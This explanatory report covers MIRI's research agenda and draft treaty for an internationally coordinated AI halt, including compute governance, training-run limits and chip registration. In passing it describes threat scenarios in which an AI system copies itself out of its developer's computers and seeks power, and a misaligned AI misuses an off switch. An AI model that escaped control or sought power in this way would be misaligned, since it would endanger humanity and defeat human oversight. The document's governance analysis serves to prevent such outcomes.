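# MIRI's technical governance research agenda for an internationally coordinated AI halt

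## What did MIRI publish, and what does it mean by an off switch?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than humans. In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda on how governments could keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries should build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide before anyone has decided to stop it, and they list about 400 research questions around this central proposal. They call those means an Off Switch and the stop itself a Halt. They write for their team, not for MIRI as a whole.

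### From alignment research to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounted this history in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024) and explained why the institute was changing course again. An engineering-heavy research push that began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, in the words of Nate Soares, who then led the institute, and nothing that replaced it looked promising enough.

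In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, a change it announced in January 2024. It did so partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of its researchers more than they expected, which made the time left for alignment research look shorter. People outside the field also turned out to be willing to listen. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

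Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's recently hired research manager, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought that research remained the institute's real advantage beyond the short term, and wanted more of it to go into technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. The 2025 agenda looks much like what she asked for. One of the four aims listed on MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page is to make sure that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement on the need.

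### A capacity and its use

Bourgon's update had already included the idea of the Off Switch as a second-best option. He wrote that where governments lack the will for a moratorium, the goal should be the legal and technical ability to impose one later. Barnett and Scher made this fallback their main request.

Barnett and Scher define an Off Switch as the infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects across the world. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. It would need to be able to find unsafe systems and projects quickly, shut them down, and establish that nobody is continuing elsewhere. The Off Switch could have levels that differ in how long the stop lasts and which activities it forbids. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a first version might work inside the United States alone.

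A Halt is a coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment. It would last as long as safety requires, which Barnett and Scher think could mean decades. Governments could build an Off Switch and never use it. A Halt could also happen without an Off Switch, for example if the United States raced towards powerful AI, became alarmed by what it was building and stopped in a hurry. Barnett and Scher consider this much worse than halting with an Off Switch already in place.

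MIRI wants a Halt but asks only for the capacity to halt, partly because, it says, there is currently no consensus for a Halt. Building the Off Switch commits nobody to using it, and it does not require governments to agree on how dangerous AI is. A government that does not fear misaligned AI might still want to know who holds large numbers of AI chips, or be able to keep a model that helps with biological weapons away from terrorists. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the agenda, adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, so a government that waits until it wants a Halt may be unable to have one.

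Barnett and Scher call it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. The principle may be uncontroversial, but building that ability would require large concessions from states for a halt they might never use. They would have to let others count their chips and check what their data centres are doing while they still disagree about whether the danger is real. Whoever controls the switch could also abuse it. Barnett and Scher concede some risk of this, but argue that a multilateral treaty with the same obligations for every party would carry less of it than the alternatives.

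### Four scenarios and how the authors rate them

The alternatives are three other courses that AI development might take.

In the *US National Project*, the US government takes charge of AI development and races to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humanity in every strategically relevant activity). It then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher draw this scenario from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Light-Touch*, companies keep developing AI with little government interference, which is how MIRI described the situation as of April 2026. In *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and perhaps sabotaging a few. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had described a similar arrangement called Mutual Assured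 AI Malfunction.

Barnett and Scher rate all four scenarios on the risks they most want to avoid. Loss of control means AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of their own goals, which Barnett and Scher think would probably end in extinction. Misuse means catastrophic harm by malicious or careless people. War means conflict between great powers over AI, and lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

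| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements and aren't based on probabilities. They say the ratings follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. This matters most for the top row, where the scenario described is a Halt that works. A Halt that half the world ignored would be rated differently, and so might one that a coalition had to enforce against a country that refused to join. The agenda's unanswered questions include how governments should respond to violations and how they would de-escalate afterwards, which is in some tension with the "Low" rating for war. The ratings also use a single scale for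 very different harms, even though humanity could recover from many wars and acts of terrorism but not from extinction.

Barnett and Scher also see problems with the Halt, the option they favour. Its "Mid" rating for lock-in reflects a problem they acknowledge elsewhere in the agenda, that central control over the world's AI chips would be a major opportunity for authoritarians. They add that a Halt is hard to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy". It would give researchers time, but they would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely afterwards. Barnett and Scher mostly leave that problem to them, but suggest that a single international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, might one day resume the work.

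### The stages of a Halt

Barnett and Scher divide a Halt into stages, which apply however the world arrives at it.

The path to a halt may start with an emergency, such as an AI system with goals of its own copying itself out of its developer's computers and trying to gain power. Governments would first have to contain the system, a stage Barnett and Scher call *acute risk mitigation*. If humanity survives, such an emergency could also be what they call a warning shot, an event that makes the world far more aware of the danger. This stage is optional because governments could decide to stop before anything goes wrong, and MIRI points out that a warning before the calamity is not guaranteed.

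A *short-term pause* comes next and lasts months to years. It is meant to stop dangerous work with existing tools while governments negotiate and build better ones. Who has to take part depends on how far ahead American companies are. If they were far enough ahead, the United States might pause alone for a while and use its lead to bargain for an international agreement, and the sacrifice involved in pausing would show other countries that it was serious. If the lead were small or nonexistent, China would have to pause at the same time.

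The goal is a *long-term moratorium*, which has to be global. Barnett and Scher say that it should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", and end only when humanity has justified confidence that further development will not cause catastrophe. Narrow AI systems for biology and medicine could continue, and the list of permitted systems would grow as understanding improved. Distinguishing permitted work from forbidden work is among the hardest practical problems in the proposal.

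### How models are built, and why governments would watch the chips

A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. In *pre-training*, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a fragment of a word), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *post-training*, developers refine the model on smaller sets of material, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. *Inference* is running the finished model with its weights fixed.

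Each step is simple arithmetic, in enormous quantity. Engineers count it in FLOP, single operations on a chip, and a common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text (round numbers, for illustration). It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that often serves as a yardstick, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. One such chip would need nearly 500 years. Ten thousand of them would need about two and a half weeks, if fast cables let them exchange their results continually. Ordinary processors are no substitute at this scale, because they carry out far fewer of these operations at once. People in the field use the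 word *compute* both for the chips and for the amount of calculation they do.

Inference takes much less compute per use. The same rule of thumb gives about 2 × N operations for each token, which a single chip can do in a fraction of a second for this model. Companies need vast numbers of chips for inference only because they serve millions of people. So a copy of a finished model is fairly easy to run in secret, although a large training run is hard to hide. Post-training makes regulation harder. Barnett and Scher observe that if a modest amount of it can make an existing model dangerous, governments have to monitor even small amounts of compute.

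*Compute governance* means controlling AI by controlling AI chips. Barnett and Scher give four reasons for it, citing a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Large numbers of chips are detectable because they sit in big buildings that draw a great deal of power. Advanced training requires them. Chips are also easy to count, unlike ideas or talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Anyone who wants a large stock of advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, so governments need to put pressure on only those few.

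None of this is permanent. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, developers may learn to spread training over many scattered sites, and countries that now depend on imports may learn to make their own chips. Barnett and Scher accept that all three threaten the approach, so controlling chips is partly an argument for acting soon.

### How the questions are sorted

Some entries in the catalogue are ready-made projects, but Barnett and Scher say many are still a step or two short of that. The tag *NC* marks a question that is not yet concrete. *GOV* and *DEV* mark work that suits people inside the US government and at AI developers, respectively, usually because outsiders lack the necessary access. *F* marks questions for the future that nobody can make much progress on now. Starred entries are the ones Barnett and Scher think are especially important, and with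 their sub-questions they make up about 40% of the projects.

Seven of the starred questions come from the chapter on the Off Switch and the Halt:

- What is the detailed design of an Off Switch, and how does the world build it?
- How can its advocates create a common understanding of AI risks and win support from the parties whose agreement it needs?
- What should AI projects and the US government do in an AI emergency, both to limit the harm and to learn the right lessons?
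- Which compute would governments have to monitor once a Halt begins, given the trends in how much compute frontier AI needs?
- How can governments monitor the compute they know about, so that nobody uses it to violate a Halt?
- How can developers and governments protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that make AI more capable?
- What other levers exist, apart from compute and security?

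Three more come from a chapter of general questions and bear on a Halt just as directly. One is whether compute governance is viable at all, including whether controls on chips could sustain a long moratorium. The other two concern forecasts of what models will be able to do and trends in the cost of inference. Barnett and Scher also star questions about the size of the American lead and ways to reduce racing between nations, because the answers determine whether a pause can start in one country.

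Barnett and Scher describe support from key decision-makers as the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch, but only one of the agenda's seven questions is about persuading anybody. The agenda covers the institutions that would run a pause only briefly because, they say, these are outside their area of expertise. They name two earlier lists of open problems as the closest to their own, but theirs differs in centering on the Halt.

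### What the agenda takes for granted

Barnett and Scher list in an appendix the assumptions that would change their plans if they proved substantially wrong. Two of these concern political and technical feasibility: that countries can reach enough consensus for a long, coordinated Halt, and that governments can enforce it through chips, monitoring and restrictions on certain kinds of research.

A third assumption is that alignment is a hard technical problem, and that advanced AI systems with the wrong goals could well take control from humanity. The argument depends on this more than on anything else in the appendix except feasibility. Barnett and Scher also assume that no one wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would cause extinction whichever country built it. That would no longer hold if alignment turned out to be easy. Much of the argument for a decades-long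 moratorium would also fail, since the world would be giving up years of medical and economic progress to avoid a smaller danger. Barnett and Scher do not argue at length that alignment is hard, and refer readers to other work. Someone who disagrees could still want an Off Switch to prevent terrorism or maintain military stability, but would have much less reason to support a long halt.

MIRI also assumes that dangerous systems will arrive within years to decades, and that AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than ten years. (When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away, with one outlier at 52 years.) The remaining assumptions are that defensive technology will often fail to keep up with offensive uses, especially biological weapons, that the US government will come to treat AI as a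 serious national security issue, and that China will respond.

As evidence that a halt is politically feasible, Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out substances that destroy the ozone layer. They admit that neither fits well. The technologies that countries gave up in such cases often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to armies and businesses right up to the moment when it has to stop. On the technical side, the team has since gone further than the agenda by drafting a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. This is an assessment of their own design, and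 they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also write that the political will to implement it does not yet exist.

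## What would an off switch consist of, and how ready are its parts?

The first starred question in the agenda's Off Switch chapter is what a detailed design would look like. Barnett and Scher gave it priority because plans for an Off Switch had no concrete goal, and a design would show which intermediate steps were worth taking. Their team has since published two partial answers. The first, from July 2025, lists measures that a Halt might need and grades each by how ready the technology was. The second, from November 2025, is a full draft of an international agreement.

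### What the designers would have to decide

Barnett and Scher ask which levels of the switch would suit different degrees of political will. The level needed also depends on the danger, since keeping one model away from terrorists is a much smaller job than stopping every large training run in the world.

The smallest useful off switch may be one that covers only the United States. Barnett and Scher leave open whether the president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which laws. Scher and colleagues later estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. If that is roughly right, a purely American switch would be useful mainly in an emergency or as an opening move in negotiations.

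An off switch needs an institution to operate it. Barnett and Scher ask which American agency could do this, what the chain of command would be, and whether the world would need a new institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The operator would have to protect the switch from officials who want to seize power, from hackers, and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

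False alarms are another problem. An authority that acts on weak evidence will sometimes stop harmless and useful work, which is expensive and would probably make people less willing to obey the next time. If it waits for strong evidence, the dangerous system may already exist and have spread. Barnett and Scher ask what the right balance is but do not propose one. They point out that the decision has to rest on forecasts, since pressing the switch too late would be fatal.

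A Halt could also become impossible before anyone orders it, because once a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies. Barnett and Scher want a test that would identify such models before release. One candidate is whether the model makes AI research five times as fast. Another is whether the world could still carry out a Halt if everyone had a copy.

### Thirty-five measures and their grades

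The last big design question is which parts take so long to build that governments must start early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a short workshop paper, lists 35 measures in six groups and grades the technological readiness of each. High means that no technological hurdle remains, medium means that real-world use would still take significant effort, and low means that nobody has a working prototype and important aspects of the measure are still undefined.

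The table gives the number of measures at each grade, with an example.

| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | 3, e.g. tracking shipments through manufacturers | 1: gathering chips in declared data centres | 1: chips that report their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | 2, e.g. verifiably shutting down a chip factory | 2, e.g. restricting equipment and materials | 1: checking that new chips contain the required controls |
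| Compute monitoring | 2, e.g. setting limits on training compute | 3, e.g. chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | 3, e.g. monitoring consumer computers |
| Other monitoring | 4, e.g. espionage | 2, e.g. auditors inside AI companies | 1: AI systems as auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | 2, e.g. restricting the open release of models | 2, e.g. protecting weights from theft | 2, e.g. models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
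| Research | 2, e.g. tracking key researchers | 2, e.g. defining and banning dangerous research | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Fifteen of the 35 measures get the top grade, but the grades assess only technology, so they don't show that a Halt is nearly half ready. Espionage, tracking researchers and closing chip factories all score High because governments know how to do them, regardless of whether their citizens or trading partners would approve. Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary best estimates and don't give reasons for individual grades.

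Some of the measures also combine tasks too different for a single grade to describe. "Monitor or restrict at the datacenter level", which is graded High, includes installing kill switches and limiting the connections between chips, but also workload classification, which means working out from outside measurements what kind of AI job a set of chips is running. Cutting the power to a building is easy, but telling from its power use whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions is a research problem.

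Still, one pattern in the grades probably survives these objections. The measures that score High mostly rely on people, paperwork and buildings, such as inspectors, shipping records, reporting rules and whistleblowers. Three of the eight Low grades go to hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that report or restrict how people use it. These features would let a government forbid one use of a chip and permit another without posting inspectors everywhere. So a crude Halt, in which governments find the big data centres and switch off whatever they can't check, looks much closer to ready than a selective one that lets useful work continue.

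How many of the listed measures a government needs depends on when it acts. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training, post-training and inference. If governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, limits on large training runs may be enough. If they act afterwards, they have to control who can run or modify the model. They may also need to protect its weights from theft (Medium) or monitor ordinary people's computers (Low), and these measures are less ready than limits on training.

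### Five plans for using them

Barnett and colleagues then check which of the measures each of five plans would need, marking them as required, maybe required or helpful. They devised two of the plans and took the other three, which were among the few detailed enough to assess, from other people, who don't necessarily endorse the results.

*Last-minute Wake-up* is a plan for the case where leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. It requires the least political foresight of the plans, but leaves the most to do quickly. Leaders would first contain the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of chips and strictly limit training. Because capable models would already exist, they might also have to restrict post-training and inference. They would also ban research that makes training cheaper and tighten security at AI companies.

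A *Chip Production Moratorium* would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the chips needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Only dozens of factories can make advanced chips, and these factories are expensive, large and fragile. Rival states could see for themselves whether production had stopped, without needing to work out how anyone's chips were being used. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium on the others.

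A moratorium on new chips would leave the existing ones in place. Barnett and colleagues say that controls on those chips and on research would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. This is hard to reconcile with what the same team wrote four months later, when Scher and colleagues argued that limiting only compute or only algorithms would let AI advance through the other. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a fixed stock of chips would be about 59,000 times as useful for training. Algorithmic progress might slow if researchers had no new chips for their experiments, but it would have to slow enormously for the moratorium to work on its own.

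The other three plans come from outside MIRI. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Developers would need licences above certain amounts of compute and would have to justify the safety of their systems. Some capabilities, such as AI that improves itself, would be banned. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) targets AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. It proposes using controls in chips to limit the compute that goes into systems that combine these traits, and increasing developers' legal liability for them. The plan therefore depends on hardware that Barnett and colleagues grade Low. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues combine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their scheme of sabotage threats, with export controls and better security to keep AI from rogue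 actors.

All five plans require substantial control over compute, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also require keeping capable models from spreading, by securing their weights and limiting open release. Most rely on some measures with Low readiness. The agreement about compute partly reflects the selection, since Barnett and colleagues picked plans that involve some kind of halt and already believed that chips were the main place to intervene. But even the plan based on threats requires information about rivals' chips.

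They therefore prioritize two kinds of work that have to start early. One is developing hardware-enabled mechanisms, because nobody can improvise them in a crisis. The other is tracking AI chips internationally, which governments already know how to begin and which gets harder as the chips spread.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The readiness paper lists the parts of an off switch. Scher and colleagues show how those parts might fit together in an agreement with fifteen articles, each with a commentary and most with historical precedents. They borrow from arms control treaties, particularly the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

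*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher and colleagues present their own draft as an illustration. They expect governments would in practice divide its contents among several agreements, and they say readers should treat its numbers as guesses.

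The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include nearly every country. MIRI has compared it to a defensive military coalition. Members could keep AI chips and buy more under supervision, while nonmembers would normally get none. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is delicate. It has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows it. It also admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI.

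An Executive Council sits at the top. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules. Either government can veto the body's decisions. If a limit turns out to be dangerous, the body's Director-General can change it at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

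Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly, and they argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If new techniques made smaller training runs dangerous, the United States or China could block a lower limit. Inspections of suspicious sites also need consensus, so either government could block one on its own soil. The draft partly compensates by having each government run its own verification using its intelligence services, and by giving both all the information the technical body has.

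The central obligation is not to develop superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could do very little with that definition, because the only conclusive test would be to let the AI try. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

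Much else would stay legal. Companies could keep running existing models, including today's chatbots. Developers could build specialised systems for medicine, materials science or robotics, and the technical body could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars even from the upper limit on training. Companies would still own their chips, though small clusters might have to move into bigger, monitored buildings. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips, although the Council could cap production. Separate articles restrict research that would make dangerous AI easier to build, and others cover enforcement and withdrawal.

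Scher and colleagues considered banning chip production or destroying existing chips. Either would give the world more warning if a country broke the agreement, because that country would first have to rebuild an industry. They decided against both because they think inspectors can track chips and because chips are so useful, but they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

Judged by the July grades, the draft mostly uses parts that are ready or nearly ready. At first, inspectors with physical access to the chips do the checking, with help from cameras, records and measurements. Controls inside the chips are added later, if someone manages to build them. If inspectors can't tell whether a set of chips is doing something forbidden, the owner has to switch it off. This fallback makes the agreement less dependent on unfinished technology, but a great many chips will have to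 be switched off if verification works badly, and nobody can know in advance how many.

### The limits on training and on chips

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the compute used in training, which inspectors can measure. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they want to prevent dangerous models from being created, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Numerical limits are common in arms control because they leave less room for argument about wording. Countries have also accepted limits below what they already had, as when navies scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

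The draft sets three limits on training. The right-hand column shows how long a cluster of 16 H100 chips would take to reach each one, assuming the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

| Total training compute | Rule above this limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | About a week |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training of this size, including on models older than the agreement | About ten weeks |
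| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training, unless the technical body grants an exemption | About two years |

Anyone can train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Models of this size have appeared harmless so far, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Above it, the developer must show the technical body its code and data before training starts. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. By testing models from this middle band, the technical body could also see whether AI was improving despite the ban on research.

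The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took three times that much computation to train. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take six times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

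That margin is thin if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, because a training run at the limit would then match DeepSeek-V3 after about one year. DeepSeek-V3 didn't cause a catastrophe, so there is some further room above it, but nobody knows how much. The limit on training therefore can't stay effective for decades unless the restrictions on research also work or the Council keeps lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in the 2026 conference version.

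The 10²³ FLOP limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

The fourth number in the draft is 16 H100 chips. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than that would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues count other makes of chip in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. A higher limit would make illegal training too easy, and a lower one would mean searching for clusters that are very hard to find. They expect even 16 to be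 a challenge, and say the technical body might later have to reduce it to eight.

They justify the number 16 partly by the two years that such a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on new models. The threshold protects the post-training limit much less well, because the same cluster would reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Someone could download a large model released before the agreement and exceed the post-training limit using chips that nobody had to register, if the model fit in the chips' memory. It is uncertain whether ten weeks of post-training could make such a model dangerous.

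### Which questions the draft settles

In their draft, Scher and colleagues choose answers to several of the agenda's design questions. The United States and China would jointly control the off switch through a new institution, and the switch would cover training above a fixed amount of compute, plus certain research. These choices are reasonable for a draft and give critics something to argue with, but they aren't findings. In particular, the draft contains no evidence that either government would accept them.

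The proposed limits forbid all large training runs, even though most might well be harmless, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and setting the limit too high could lead to extinction. This is sensible for someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, but for someone who thinks the danger is small, it means giving up many useful models to prevent something unlikely.

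The draft agreement is less developed on levels of restriction. It has essentially one, though officials can adjust the numerical limits. An appendix describes six stages by which governments might reach the agreement and eventually move beyond it, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then share confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving the safety problems, and the sixth is for carefully building superintelligence.

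The first three stages are the closest thing in the document to an Off Switch. The agreement itself is a Halt, because its restrictions apply once it is in force and it has no provision for members to build the machinery and wait to use it. MIRI mainly asks for the Off Switch, but its most detailed design is for a Halt already in effect. A government that wanted only the option to halt would have to work from the appendices, where the steps are much vaguer.

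The domestic questions also remain largely open. Scher and colleagues mention some American legal tools, such as taking private property for public use with compensation, which could help move chips into monitored buildings. They don't work out whether a president could order a halt alone or which agency would carry it out. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency to guard against abuse of the switch, but give little detail on any of them.

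The agreement leaves some of the hardest technical matters to annexes that nobody has written. These would have to define an AI chip precisely, specify how officials monitor an approved training run, and set out the methods for watching chip factories. Once the agreement is in force, the technical body would choose the methods for checking what chips are doing and lead the research to improve them.

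## Which chips would have to be found and registered, and can they be?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and register it. The agenda includes two questions about this, "Where is the compute?" and "What compute needs to be monitored?" Barnett and Scher want governments to monitor as little compute as they safely can. That minimum depends mostly on how quickly a hidden group of chips could complete a forbidden training run.

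### Where to draw the line

The time a training run takes is

time = C / (N × p × u),

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually reach. For 16 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's upper limit) takes 10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

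Scher and colleagues give two years for the same chips because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. The 8-bit format is the better assumption for setting a limit, because anyone breaking the rules would use the fastest format that worked. Under these assumptions, the upper limit equals about 11,700 days of work by one H100, which can be divided among any number of chips.

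| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned deadline for finding it | Power used by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 70 MW |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 7 MW |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 700 kW |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 70 kW |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 11 kW |

The deadlines come from an appendix to the draft. If governments met them, they would find clusters of most sizes just before those clusters could finish a forbidden training run. Sites with 100,000 chips are the exception because they could finish one within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those sites are.

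The two-year deadline is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues expect owners to have reported every cluster by day 100, so the extra time is presumably for finding the owners who didn't.

The formula doesn't determine where governments should set the registration threshold. If they wanted a single unregistered cluster to need at least one year to reach the limit, they could set the threshold at 32 chips. If they wanted it to need ten years, they would have to set the threshold at three chips and look for machines in people's homes. The draft's threshold of 16 would be too high if people learned to train one model across many small sites, since ten groups of 16 chips could reach the limit in about ten weeks. Governments would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

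In the draft, chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. Two standard H100 servers with eight chips each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building would require registration. A single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's newer systems, is over the limit.

The draft counts total computing power, whatever the chips were designed for. This covers people who buy gaming cards in bulk, but also military and intelligence computers that have nothing to do with AI. Barnett and Scher had already identified AI chips in sensitive military facilities as a problem for international monitoring. The draft would let such facilities rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, though other countries might reasonably suspect that a secret project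 would be housed there.

### Building the register

The register would start with declarations from owners of large enough clusters, who would have to tell the government where the chips are, their type and number, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Governments would send updated lists every 90 days to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. They would also need its approval to move any AI chips, and would have to request it at least 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials had certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

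Officials would then compare the declarations with sales records from the previous few years. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei know whom they supplied, and so do companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. If a cloud company bought 5,000 chips and declared 4,000, investigators would know to ask it about the other 1,000. Scher and colleagues think this would help even against secret government projects, which have probably bought chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. It would work less well if the buyer were a shell company that had already passed the chips on.

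*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes more thorough records. Every advanced chip would have a unique ID, and producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, from the factory to the data centre and finally to destruction. This would be simplest for new chips, because their makers could add the ID during production. Somebody would have to reconstruct the history of chips already in use.

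Next, inspectors would count the chips at the declared sites. The racks of servers and the cooling equipment make a large data centre easy to recognise from inside. An owner could move chips between visits, so Scher and colleagues want staff at the major data centres from the first day to stop anyone taking chips out. Large data centres could stay where they are, with cameras and other security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would move their chips into shared, monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage this by subsidising the electricity or buying the chips.

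Location checks on the chips could show whether any had moved since the last inspection. One method is to send a chip a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice closer, because signals in optical fibre are slower. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The check also requires proof that the reply came from that chip, since a smuggler could otherwise leave a cheap computer behind to answer for it.

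### Searching for undeclared sites

A register made from declarations and sales records would miss chips whose owners had hidden them and their paperwork. The best clue to a large number of hidden chips is their electricity use. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 use as much as a small city. That many chips need substations and heavy transmission lines, which satellites can photograph, and they give off heat that thermal cameras can detect. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites.

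A cheater could hide the chips somewhere that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, along with desalination plants and other heavy users, in case someone has turned one into a data centre.

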